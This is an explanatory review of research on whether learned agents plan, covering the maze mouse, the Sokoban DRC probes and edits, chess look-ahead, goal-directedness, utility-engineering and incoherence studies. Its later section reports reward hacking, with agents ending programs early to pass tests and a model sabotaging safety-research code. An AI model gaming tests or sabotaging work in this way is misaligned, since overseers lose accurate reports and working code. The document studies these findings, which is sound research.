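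Every training maze had only one route to each square, so a better test of planning would be to open a wall, creating a second, shorter route to the cheese, and see whether the mouse takes it. An experimenter could repeat this in many mazes where the shorter route starts by leading away from both the cheese and the corner.

### The bet on DreamerV3

The commenter who had predicted that the consequentialist view would outperform the shard view thought this network was too weak to reveal much about more capable agents. Turner replied that the mouse reached the cheese in nearly every training run, and that a network with a quarter as many channels per layer did too. The commenter asked whether the results would hold for DreamerV3, which learns a world model and uses it to train a policy. DreamerV3 is a successor to DreamerV2, the agent that failed the original LoCA test.

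The two discussed what would happen if someone trained DreamerV3 with cheese in the same 5 by 5 region and then tested it with the cheese placed anywhere in the maze. For comparison, the original mouse reached the cheese in 69.1 percent of test mazes in the forum post's analysis.

| Result for DreamerV3 | Commenter | Turner |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the cheese in more than 90% of test mazes | would bet at even odds | would be somewhat surprised |
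| Reaches it in more than 99% | about 1 to 4, or a 20% chance | would be very surprised |

Turner never gave odds, though he offered to read more about the algorithm and do so if he and the commenter disagreed enough. The commenter offered a small bounty to anyone who ran the experiment, but nobody seems to have published a result.

Turner also said that DreamerV3 would be a substantially different case if it planned with its world model when choosing a move, but its policy network receives the world model's current state and outputs an action without comparing simulated futures. A score above 90 percent would therefore show that this kind of training produces cheese-seeking that generalises better, but the resulting agent could still fit any of the three models. A score near 69 percent, with the same dependence on distance, would be more informative, because it would show that learning a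 world model doesn't remove the mouse's context-dependent behaviour.

The commenter made another prediction that would be easier to test. If the cheese appeared in both the top-right and bottom-right regions during training, the same kind of network should reach it in well over 69 percent of test mazes. Turner tentatively expected that a mouse trained this way would end up far to the right, either high or low, when it missed the cheese. Either experiment should count only mazes with a decision square, as the 69.1 percent figure does, because a mouse that runs to the corner also collects any cheese on its way.

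## Looking inside a network for planning

The maze experiments left open whether the mouse predicts where its moves lead. Researchers can test this more directly by looking for a plan in the network's activations, altering it, and seeing what the agent does.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how to do this for an agent with no built-in planner. They count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on the result. Their tests come down to four steps:

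1. Train a probe, which is a simple classifier, to predict the agent's future moves from its present activations.
2. Apply the probe after each stage of computation and watch whether a plan takes shape and changes before the agent acts.
3. Write a different plan into the activations and check whether the agent carries it out.
4. Make the agent wait before its first move and check whether the extra computation improves its plans and its results.

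Each of these tests can mislead on its own. The corridor agent with a table of cached heuristics always goes right, so a probe could predict all its future moves even though it has no plan. An edit may work only because it triggers the next move. Extra time can help any network that refines its answers gradually, whether or not it compares plans.

### An agent that learned Sokoban by trial and error

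Bush and colleagues used Sokoban levels with four boxes to push onto four targets on an 8 by 8 grid.

Arthur Guez and colleagues at DeepMind introduced the agent's design, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), in 2019. It is a recurrent network, which means it has a memory that it repeatedly updates. The memory consists of grids of numbers, with one position for each square of the board. Three layers update it in turn using small filters, so each square's numbers depend mainly on those of its neighbours, along with a summary of the whole board. The agent runs through all three layers three times before every move, and each run is called a *tick*. Its memory carries over to the next move.

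Training was model-free, and after 250 million moves the agent solved 97.3 percent of new levels. DRC agents have outperformed MuZero at Sokoban, although MuZero searches with a learned world model. That made researchers suspect that DRC agents plan internally, but complex learned heuristics could also have explained their success.

### Reading the plan

The researchers trained one probe to predict, for each square, the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Another predicted the direction from which the agent would next enter the square. Both could also answer "never". For each possible answer *k*, the probe computes a score

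$$l_k = w_k \cdot g$$

from the 32 numbers *g* that one layer stores for that square, using a learned vector *w* for that answer. It then picks the answer with the highest score. A probe this simple, with 160 parameters, has little room to work out the agent's future by itself. As a further check, Bush and colleagues trained similar probes on the picture of the board instead of the agent's memory.

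Most squares are never involved in a push, so a probe that always predicted "never" would usually be right. The researchers therefore used the macro F1 score, which gives each of the five classes equal weight. In all three layers, probes that read the memory scored far higher than those that read the board. Giving the memory probes the numbers for neighbouring squares as well barely raised their scores, which suggests that the agent stores each part of its plan at the square it concerns.

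Together, the predictions for all the squares usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, sometimes with a piece missing. These routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time. This resembles *bidirectional search*, in which a planner works from both the start and the goal until the two paths meet. In some levels, the agent began with a direct route that was impossible and replaced it with a longer one. In others, it changed which box it would push to which target.

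The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is weaker than the evidence that it represents them, because it comes from selected examples. Some of these examples are demanding, though, because they involve changes the agent had not seen in training. It kept forming plans when the researchers added boxes and targets, or made walls appear and disappear.

### Making the agent take the long way

To edit the plan, Bush and colleagues added a probe's vector to the agent's memory at a chosen square:

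$$g' = g + w_k$$

The researchers built levels with a short and a long route to the same result. In one set, the agent walked these routes to reach the boxes. In the other, it pushed the last box along them to its target. Without any edit, the agent took the short route. The researchers then added the "never" vector along the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long one. They counted an edit as successful if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the edits with random vectors of similar size.

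| Layer edited | Long walk, probe vectors | Long walk, random vectors | Long push, probe vectors | Long push, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random vectors sometimes diverted the agent too, some far more often than others. The clearest result is for layer 3, where the probe vectors worked about 20 times as often as random ones.

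The edits gave a direction only for the first square of the long route, and the agent filled in the rest, so the edits probably did more than trigger the next move. It is less clear whether the word "never" changed the agent's intention or its belief about which squares it could use. The cheese channels in the maze network have the same ambiguity. In either case, the stored moves influence what the agent does many steps later.

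### Time to think

Bush and colleagues next made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of each of 1,000 levels, which gave it 15 extra ticks per level. The probes predicted its later moves more accurately over those ticks, so the plan was getting closer to what the agent eventually did. The agent also solved more of the difficult levels.

These abilities appeared together during training. The researchers tested a saved copy of the agent after every million moves, up to 50 million, and copies with a more readable plan tended to gain more from the extra time. We would expect this correlation if the agent uses the time to improve the plan, but it could also arise because both abilities improve with practice.

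Earlier work found that DRC agents often pause spontaneously before acting, and their plans change faster during the pauses. The agent loses 0.1 points per step and gains 10 for solving a level. Ignoring discounting, a three-step pause is therefore worthwhile if it raises the chance of solving the level by at least 3 percentage points.

### How the plan grows from both ends

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) went further and worked out much of how a DRC agent builds its plan. They studied an agent trained for 2 billion steps, whose three layers have 96 channels in all. In 59 of these, which they call *path channels*, the numbers represent future movement, so the plan can be read without a probe. A high number at a square in a "box right" channel, for example, means that the agent will push a box right from that square.

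The researchers tested this by erasing what the path channels had carried over from earlier moves, which lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6 percent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by only 10.5 percent. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still lowered it by 41.3 percent, so the number of channels explains only part of the difference.

Taufeeque and colleagues also tried to change the agent's next action. Editing the box channels succeeded in 86.3 percent of cases, compared with 82.5 percent for edits based on a probe. For the channels that represent the agent's own movement, the figures were 53.2 and 20.7 percent. They think the probes had also given weight to channels that were merely correlated with the plan.

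The network builds its plan using filters, or *kernels*. Suppose a box is on square 1 of a corridor and its target is on square 7. The finished plan needs a "push right" mark on squares 1 to 6. One set of kernels detects the box and the target and marks squares 1 and 6. Others, the *plan-extension kernels*, copy a mark to the next square in line. In a simplified version where each update adds one square at each end, the marks spread to squares 2 and 5, then to 3 and 4. This completes the plan in two updates, whereas extending it from the box alone would take five.

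Separate kernels let a path turn a corner by passing activation from one direction's channel to another's, for example from "right" to "down". These kernels are weaker than the ones for going straight, so the network tends to extend a path in a straight line until something blocks it. Negative activations at walls and targets stop the path from growing through them.

### Dead ends and rival paths

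Those negative activations also let the network abandon a dead end. In one level, a path growing backward from the target reached a junction and went straight on, because the kernels tend to extend paths in a straight line. It turned at a wall, then hit another. The kernels that had extended the path now spread the negative activation back along it. Once the path had weakened as far back as the junction, another branch could grow, and it met the path coming from the box.

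Taufeeque and colleagues checked the explanation by making the activations at the last wall positive. The network no longer backtracked, and its plan went straight through the wall. They then repeated the test on transitions from 512 levels in which part of a plan had faded next to a negative activation. Making that activation positive prevented the fading in 85.1 percent of cases in the channels for distant moves, but in only 48.9 percent in the channels for moves within about ten steps. They note that negative activations in the short-term channels also have other functions, including settling conflicts between paths.

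When two paths would send the same box in different directions, the channels for those directions suppress each other at the box's square, and a slightly stronger path soon eliminates the other. After the researchers removed the connections responsible, both paths stayed active. Two boxes may need to cross the same square in different directions at different times, and without the separate channels for distant moves, the plan for one box could erase the plan for the other.

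Taufeeque and colleagues found the same kinds of channel and kernel in four more networks they trained from different random starts. Their account doesn't yet explain how the agent decides when to leave one box and work on another.

The learned kernels also have a limited range. The network trained on 10 by 10 boards, including the outer walls, and on a 40 by 40 board its plans faded after 10 to 15 squares. Multiplying the weights that maintain the plan by 1.2 let it solve one such level. The network's method could extend to larger boards, but the strengths of its learned weights were suited to small ones.

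### Look-ahead in a chess network

Earlier evidence of learned look-ahead came from chess. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela Chess Zero's network without its usual search. The network is a 15-layer transformer with separate activations for each square of the board. They selected puzzles that this network solved but a weaker one did not.

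In each puzzle, the player moves, the opponent replies and the player moves again. A probe predicted the landing square of the player's second move with 92 percent accuracy from the network's activations before the first move, compared with 15 percent for a network with random weights. Jenner and colleagues then replaced the activations on that landing square with those from a slightly altered position. The average effect was large enough to cut the probability of the correct first move from 50 percent to 13 percent. Replacing the activations on the most influential other square, excluding the altered square and the first move's landing square, would cut it only to about 37 percent.

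Jenner and colleagues followed a single line of play and did not test whether the network compares alternatives. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that it does. In puzzles with two promising lines, disrupting the squares that mattered for one line often made the network choose the other. Cruz also found traces of moves up to seven ahead, counting both players' moves, although the probes were much less accurate at that distance. The mechanism varied with the type of position. One component mattered a great deal when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved, but less in other positions.

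Even a working look-ahead mechanism may not determine the network's move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read out the move that Leela's network would have chosen at each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer had the right move but the final output was wrong. Jenner and colleagues' tests still detected look-ahead in these puzzles, and a probe could predict the player's second move with up to 79 percent accuracy. Most of the correct solutions involved a sacrifice, which the network usually replaced with a quieter move.

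Sandmann and colleagues suspected that a learned preference for safe play was overriding the solution. When they altered the activations so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 percent of the puzzles. This is good evidence that caution contributes to the failures, but the change did more than remove an override, because in a separate set, the altered network also solved 34.4 percent of the puzzles that no layer had solved before.

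In 97 percent of the failures, the network's own estimate of its winning chances was higher after the correct move than after the move it chose. The failures are better explained by a cached heuristic for safe play outweighing the result of look-ahead than by a planner following unusual values. The network therefore fits neither model A, which has only cached heuristics, nor a pure planner.

### Turner's claim about convolutional networks

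In the 2023 discussion of the maze network, a commenter asked whether a larger network, a different architecture or more training could produce an explicit search method such as A*, a standard route-finding algorithm. Turner thought this was "basically ruled out" unless the architecture changed quite a bit, because search is very awkward to represent in deep convolutional networks. The mouse's success in training shows that its network had enough capacity to learn good behaviour, but is only weak evidence about whether such networks can learn to search.

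The DRC agent is convolutional, but Turner's exception covers it because it is also recurrent. It can reuse the same kernels on every tick and continue a plan from one move to the next, while the mouse's network starts over at each move. The DRC results therefore limit Turner's claim but don't refute it. Leela's network, like the mouse's, isn't recurrent, but it is a transformer, so information can pass between any two squares within a single layer.

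A smaller experiment by Bush and colleagues comes closer to a counterexample. They trained a convolutional network with no memory, made of 24 blocks of two convolutions each, on Sokoban. Probes for box pushes became more accurate up to about the tenth block, and probes for the agent's own movement up to about the sixteenth. The network seemed to plan the boxes' routes before its own. Editing the plan in the first block also changed the network's behaviour as intended.

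Bush and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. The network had a successful plan by the tenth block in only two of the four examples they show. But if the result holds up, Turner was wrong to think that deep convolutional networks in general are so poorly suited to search. He could still be right about the mouse's network, which has 15 convolutional layers. Even the most direct route between opposite corners of a 25 by 25 maze takes 48 moves. Although the network compresses the maze to a coarser grid, 15 layers leave little room to trace a long, winding route one square at a time.

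Training also matters, because simple habits were enough for the mouse's training mazes, whereas a careless move in Sokoban can make a level unsolvable. To test whether the mouse plans anyway, researchers could train probes to predict which squares it will cross and then edit those predictions. A negative result would be hard to interpret, because the researchers have to guess how the agent represents its plan. Bush and colleagues found little when they tried their movement probe on a DRC agent trained to play a version of Pac-Man, but they had more success when they probed for only the next 16 moves.

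### Search made of heuristics

According to Taufeeque and colleagues, a search algorithm needs a representation of states, a model of which states can follow which, a rule for deciding what to explore, and a way to choose among the results. The DRC agent has at least a partial version of each. Its path channels represent future moves, its kernels encode how a push changes a box's position, its preference for straight lines guides exploration, and competition between paths determines which one it chooses.

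The kernels together perform search as defined here, which means generating several candidate plans and comparing them before acting. One could call each kernel a cached heuristic, because it copies a mark to the next square much as a reflex links a situation to a response. But the mark can describe a push from a square that the box hasn't reached yet, so the kernels apply to imagined positions, and they combine into routes that the agent can revise before it acts. This counts as search even though the comparison happens square by square and the agent may never score two complete plans side by side.

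This is also a concrete example of the step in Pope and Turner's juice story where simple predictive rules build up into a crude planner. The agent doesn't illustrate the rest of the story, in which several shards share the planner and bid for different outcomes.

### Why finding a plan does not reveal a fixed objective

Taufeeque and colleagues describe the DRC agent as a *mesa-optimiser*, a learned system that pursues a goal by internal reasoning. They compare the strength of a path's activations to a Q-value and conclude that the agent has a learned value function. The evidence that the agent searches is strong, but their experiment shows how hard it is to infer what it values.

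The agent usually takes the shorter of two routes, as we would expect if it took account of the points lost with each step. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this in a level where one route was 13 squares long and the other 7. They wrote most of both routes into the agent's memory, leaving two squares of each to fill in. The agent chose the longer route, although its six extra pushes would lose it at least 0.6 points. When the longer route had three squares left to fill in and the shorter had two, the agent chose the shorter.

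The agent tends to choose the path it finishes planning first, or the one with stronger activation if both finish together. It doesn't compare the lengths of the routes, but short routes normally take less time to plan, so the agent appears to value them. Someone inferring a fixed objective from its ordinary behaviour would probably include a penalty for each step, which the planning process never calculates.

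Seemingly irrelevant changes, such as moving the agent by one square or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, also sometimes lead it to a different plan. This resembles the context effect that model B predicts, in which an agent's evaluation of outcomes shifts with the situation. But a small change to the board could also give one path a head start in the agent's search, leading it to choose differently even if it valued the outcomes in the same way.

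Ordinary Sokoban can't settle whether the agent fits model B or model C, the planner with a fixed objective, because every level rewards the same result. A test for context dependence would need at least two results for the agent to choose between. For example, a box could have a red and a blue target with equal rewards, and the floor colour during training could be linked to which target was reachable. If the agent later preferred red on a dark floor with both targets open, researchers could write equally complete paths to both into its memory. If the preference then disappeared, that would suggest it came from a difference in how fast the paths grew. If it remained, and the paths had also started with equal strength, that would be better evidence that the floor changed how the agent evaluated the targets.

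## What is known about language-model agents

The Sokoban agent plans in its activations, but a language-model agent can also plan in writing. It receives a task as text, writes some reasoning and then outputs an action, such as a move or a computer command. Training adjusted its weights to output good next words directly, which is amortised optimisation, but each word it writes becomes part of its next input. If it writes "left ends at 1, right ends at 2, so go right", it has listed two plans, predicted their outcomes and compared them, even though an amortised function produced every word. Alternatively, it could have learned the form of such comparisons and already have chosen to go right before writing this one.

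METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, reported in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours. The best evidence on how such agents make decisions comes from smaller models and much shorter tasks.

### A language model in a gridworld

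In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open model from OpenAI. The agent saw a whole grid as text and moved one cell at a time toward a goal. The grids had sides of 7, 9, 11, 13 or 15 cells and six wall densities, from an open room to a maze without loops. The researchers used ten random grids for each of the 30 combinations of size and density, and the agent attempted each grid ten times. They checked every move against the best moves found by A* search.

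The agent made a best move 97.3 percent of the time in the smallest grids and 78.7 percent in the largest. Walls reduced accuracy more, from 100 percent in open rooms to 66.6 percent in the densest mazes. Reflecting, rotating or transposing a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the agent wasn't relying on a habit such as moving right.

These results don't distinguish a planner with limited search from an agent that follows the rule "step towards the goal", because both would do worse as walls are added. It would help to compare the tested agent with this rule as well as with A*, especially in grids where the best first move leads away from the goal.

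Some grids also contained a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the agent still picked it up in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its non-optimal moves were toward the key. In another set of grids, two equally short routes led to the goal and a useless key lay on one of them. The agent picked up the key in 67.3 percent of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4 percent, compared with 75.5 percent in matching grids without a key.

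This is close to a context test, because the key affected neither the routes nor the reward. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and this association competed with the goal in the prompt. That would fit a key shard. But the prompt explained what keys and doors do, so the agent may have wrongly expected to need the key. Holding a key is also an outcome, so an agent with a fixed objective that gives keys a little value would prefer the same route. A cleaner test would change something the agent can't collect, such as the symbol for a wall.

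### The map and the plan inside the model

Arghal and colleagues also trained probes to predict what each cell contained from the model's activations just before it began to reason. In 11 by 11 grids, a linear probe classified 39.1 percent of cells correctly, and a small neural network probe classified 75.7 percent correctly. The neural probe placed the agent and the goal within two cells of their true positions on average, even in the largest grids, but it often missed walls. An agent that mainly steps toward the goal would need roughly this information.

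The researchers then worked out the best moves on the decoded map and compared them with the agent's moves. The last column shows how many of the agent's mistakes in the real grid would have been best moves on the decoded map.

| Wall density | Best move in the real grid | Best move on the decoded map | Mistakes that fit the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 100.0% | 94.6% | no mistakes |
| 0.2 | 94.5% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
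| 0.4 | 88.9% | 90.0% | 82.4% |
| 0.6 | 87.3% | 80.3% | 49.6% |
| 0.8 | 84.4% | 75.4% | 47.8% |
| 1.0 | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |

Averaged across the five grid sizes, 57.9 percent of the agent's mistakes fit the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many mistakes come from an inaccurate map rather than a failure to pursue the goal. They may be right, but in grids with few walls, two of the four moves are often equally good, so a mistake can easily match the decoded map by chance. Overall, 86.9 percent of the agent's moves fit the real grid, while 82.5 percent fit the decoded map.

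Another probe predicted the agent's next ten moves all at once. Using activations from before the reasoning, it got the first move right 41.5 percent of the time and the first five all right 7.3 percent of the time. Random guessing would get five right about 0.1 percent of the time, but that is a weak baseline because an agent crossing a grid often repeats the same move. Using activations from after the reasoning, the probe got the first move right 66.5 percent of the time but was worse at predicting five or more moves. The map probe's accuracy also fell, from about 75 to 60 percent. The researchers suggest that, during reasoning, the model's activations come to encode less about the grid's layout and more about the next move.

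The edits that made the Sokoban evidence convincing worked less well here. The researchers replaced activations with ones from grids where the agent or the goal was in a different place. This changed the model's moves only when they edited all layers at once, and only at the words describing the grid or at the last word before the action. Editing a single layer at the positions where the probes had found the map had no effect. So the model contains information about the map and its future moves, but we don't know whether it uses the information the probes found to choose its moves.

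### Skills that an agent does not fully use

An agent can fail at a task because it lacks a skill or because it doesn't fully use a skill it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, proposed a measure that separates the two:

$$\text{goal-directedness}=\frac{R_{\text{agent}}-R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{full}}-R_{\text{random}}}$$

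The *R* values are average results on the task for the agent itself, for random choices, and for the agent if it made full use of its skills. A score of 1 means the agent makes full use of its skills, and 0 means it does no better than random. The researchers estimate an agent's skills by testing it on each part of the task separately, then simulate how well an agent fully using those skills would do on the whole task.

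In one of their Blocksworld tasks, the agent has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure a block any number of times, but each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 percent of the block's height. Suppose the blocks are 6, 8, 9 and 10 cm tall. An agent that measures each block once will rank the 8 cm block above the 9 cm block about 20 percent of the time. With nine measurements of each, this falls below 1 percent.

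The best tower is 19 cm tall, and a random pair averages 16.5 cm. The remaining numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an agent measures carefully when that is its only task, and simulation predicts that this skill would give towers averaging 18.9 cm. If its actual towers average 18.1 cm, its score is

$$\frac{18.1-16.5}{18.9-16.5}=\frac{1.6}{2.4}\approx 0.67$$

A clumsier agent scores 1 if its skills predict an average tower height of only 18.1 cm and its towers reach that average. It performs as well as the first agent but, unlike the first, uses its skills fully.

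In spring 2025, Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic with three, four and five blocks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest, though both seemed to fall slightly short on tasks that involved measuring. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Models that scored well on one task tended to score well on the others. Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when told to "really go for it", but they were still well short of what its skills predicted.

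Long inputs don't fully explain this. When Everitt and colleagues led Gemini models through the same steps one at a time in a single conversation, the models generally did better than when they had to organise the work themselves. But the researchers acknowledge that the models may have had other goals. Developers often train models to keep their answers short, and a planner with a fixed objective that penalises length would take fewer measurements than the tower needs.

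The score also doesn't show how an agent chooses. A model A agent could score 1 if its cached heuristics worked as well on the whole task as on each part. A model B agent could score poorly if its shard for careful measurement were active when someone asked for a height but not when someone asked for a tower.

### Consistent answers to one kind of question

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 language models for the kind of fixed standard that model C requires. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and repeatedly asked each model which of two outcomes it preferred. They presented each pair in both orders and averaged the answers.

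They then gave each outcome an average utility *m* and a variance *v*, chosen to make this formula fit the answers:

$$P(\text{choose }x\text{ over }y)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{m_x-m_y}{\sqrt{v_x+v_y}}\right)$$

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two outcomes have average utilities of 1 and 0 and each have a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the first 84 percent of the time.

The formula fit larger models better. In the largest, fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples of outcomes were cyclic, meaning that the model preferred *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that these models have coherent value systems.

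This doesn't favour model C over model B, though, because the researchers used the same question format throughout. If a model B agent's weights stay the same within a context, its choices there are as consistent as a model C agent's. To tell the two models apart, the researchers would need to change the context without changing the outcomes.

Mazeika and colleagues inferred from GPT-4o's answers that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They had asked whether the model preferred, for example, that some Americans or some Japanese people survive a terminal illness. A critic added to each option that the other group would die. In the critic's own runs, this change reduced the rate from 6.2 American lives per Japanese life to 1.7, and the rate between Christian and atheist lives from 5.9 to 1.4.

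The study's lead author replied that the question asked which piece of news implied a better world, so adding the deaths changed the worlds being compared. If so, the predicted outcomes changed, and a fixed objective could explain both sets of answers. But the author also agreed that the models have no single utility function, and said that letting them reason first brought the exchange rates much closer to 1. This change is harder to explain with model C, unless reasoning changed how the models interpreted each option.

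### Preferences that do not carry over

If a fixed objective guides a model's work, outcomes it ranks highly should motivate it more than those it ranks low. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models. They first measured each model's preferences using Mazeika and colleagues' method, and the fitted utilities predicted 94.4 percent of held-out choices. Then they asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and incident reports and to translate from Chinese. The prompt said that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work won a competition. A panel of other language models compared pairs of texts without being shown which outcome each prompt had offered.

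| What differed between the two prompts | Side the table reports | Share of comparisons it won |
|---|---|---|
| An outcome the model ranked high or low | High-ranked | 51.2% |
| An appeal to try hard, or none | With the appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" or "skilled" writer | "World-class" | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome, or none | Harmful | 40.5% |

Only the first result is indistinguishable from chance, with a 95 percent interval of 48.7 to 53.6 percent. The appeal worked, which shows that the models could write better and that the judges could recognize the improvement.

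This is good evidence that the models don't pursue a fixed objective that gives much weight to their measured preferences. It isn't proof, because a planner with such an objective would also ignore the sponsor if it thought the competition was fictional. The harmful outcomes show that text about consequences can affect a model's work, but not that the model predicted those consequences, since a cached heuristic triggered by harmful text would have the same effect.

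Preferences can still affect which work a model does. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), 20 models from ten providers had to carry out the tasks they chose. The models had similar preferences, and they chose the short version of a task more often when the task was tedious than when it was creative.

Some apparent inconsistency may come from how researchers ask their questions. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) asked six models to judge flights, apartments and hotels for a person whose tastes it described. Different types of question gave persistently different answers for the same person.

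*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) reports the clearest change in how a model evaluates outcomes. A probe that predicted the model's task preferences scored harmful tasks lower than harmless ones when the model acted as an ordinary assistant, and higher when the model adopted an evil persona. The tasks had not changed, so this looks like model B, but a model C agent whose only objective was to do what its prompt asks would also reverse its ranking, because a persona prompt is an instruction.

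### Steady errors and scattered errors

An agent that pursues the wrong goal should make the same kind of mistake again and again. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this idea to ask how AI systems fail. They ran a model on the same problem at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance},\qquad \text{incoherence}=\frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}$$

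Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 13 has a squared bias of 9 and no variance, so its incoherence is 0. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half is right on average, but its variance is 9, so its incoherence is 1. Both have the same total error.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Incoherence increased as models reasoned longer or took more actions, only partly because harder problems take longer. When they split answers to the same question at the median reasoning length, the longer half was much more incoherent but about equally accurate.

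Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions but less coherent on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small transformers to imitate an optimiser that steps toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. Increasing the transformers' size reduced bias much faster than variance, so they learned the correct target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. The researchers conclude that advanced AI is likely to fail more often through something like industrial accidents than through steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

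The incoherence figure cannot establish that conclusion. If a model's squared bias falls from 8 to 2 while its variance stays at 2, its incoherence rises from 20 to 50 percent, although its answers are no more scattered than before. An agent pursuing a wrong goal by varied means could also fail different tests on each run, which would count as variance. And most of the tasks had a clear right answer and no attractive wrong goal.

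The measure doesn't separate models B and C either. A model B agent that gets the same prompt many times is in the same context every time, so a shard that causes errors produces bias. The researchers also varied the worked examples before each question, but only for the science and general-knowledge questions, where a shift in values between contexts would have counted as variance. To test for shards, a researcher could measure the scatter within each context separately from the difference between the average answers in two contexts.

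### Whether reinforcement learning makes models pursue reward

A reward optimiser, in Turner's sense, prefers getting reward to completing the task when it can do only one. Coding agents often face this choice, because their reward in training can come from automatic tests that a program can pass without working as intended.

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes an agent that got reward without doing its task. During reinforcement learning, it discovered tricks such as ending a program before the tests could fail, and it often wrote in its reasoning that it intended to cheat. But passing the tests always coincided with getting the reward, as juice did with the reward for sugar in the baby's case, so the agent may have acquired a shard for passing tests. Turner's account also predicts that an agent will use such tricks once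 it has stumbled on them.

MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic provided more informative evidence in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They trained a model on documents describing reward-hacking tricks, then on coding tasks where those tricks earned reward. The model learned to use the tricks and also began to misbehave in other situations, for example by sabotaging code for safety research. When the training prompts said the tricks were acceptable, the model still used them, but most of the misbehaviour in other situations disappeared.

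The tricks earned reward in both versions, and only the prompt differed. This supports Turner's view that the effect of a reward depends on what the agent was thinking when it received the reward. If training simply made reward the model's goal, there would be little reason for the prompt to matter so much. But the result doesn't show that the model was indifferent to reward, because both versions kept using the tricks. The model had also picked up ideas about gaming tests from the documents before reinforcement learning began, and Turner conceded that reinforcement could strengthen thoughts about reward in that situation.

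The question can also be stated in terms of bias, which Hägele and colleagues divide into the average gap between a model's behaviour and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what its developers intended. Any bias in a perfect reward optimiser would come from the second gap. They worry that this gap will dominate as models improve wherever the training objective is poor, but they didn't measure it because they believed the objectives for their tasks were sound.

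A revaluation test could separate a shard for passing tests from a desire for reward. The experimenter would tell the agent that its reward now depends on something training never rewarded and the user doesn't want, such as the number of blank lines in a file. An agent that pursued reward and believed this would add blank lines, while one with a shard for passing tests would keep gaming the tests. The experimenter would have to present the new rule as a fact about scoring, because an obedient agent might otherwise treat it as a request.

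### Running the two tests on a language-model agent

*CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024) tested 35 language models on a task that psychologists use to separate model-based from model-free choice. The agent first chooses between two options. Each usually leads to one place and occasionally to another, and each place has two further options that may contain treasure. If the first choice leads to its unusual destination and the agent finds treasure there, a model-free learner tends to repeat that choice, while a model-based learner switches to the other first option, which usually leads there. Larger models were more model-based, and GPT-4 was more model-based than people. But the models could read their whole history before each choice, and they may have learned from psychology papers how a planner would respond.

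A revaluation test for current agents should therefore use an invented world. The experimenter could describe the junction and its two branches in separate notes, each containing one connection between places with made-up names. The experimenter would then add a last note stating that the reward at the end of one branch is now 1 instead of 4. None of the notes would state which first move is better, so the agent would have to combine several of them. If it switches branches only when it can reason in writing, the writing is probably part of how it predicts outcomes. If it also switches without writing, it may be planning in its activations, or it may have learned a shortcut for this kind of puzzle.

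An agent that has to explore the world by itself is harder to test. Arghal and colleagues found that when part of the grid was hidden, GPT-OSS-20B and the much stronger GPT-5.1-Thinking both retraced their steps needlessly and headed for dead ends they had already seen. The models' written reasoning was almost entirely about the next move. An agent could therefore fail a revaluation test simply because it didn't use what it had seen earlier.

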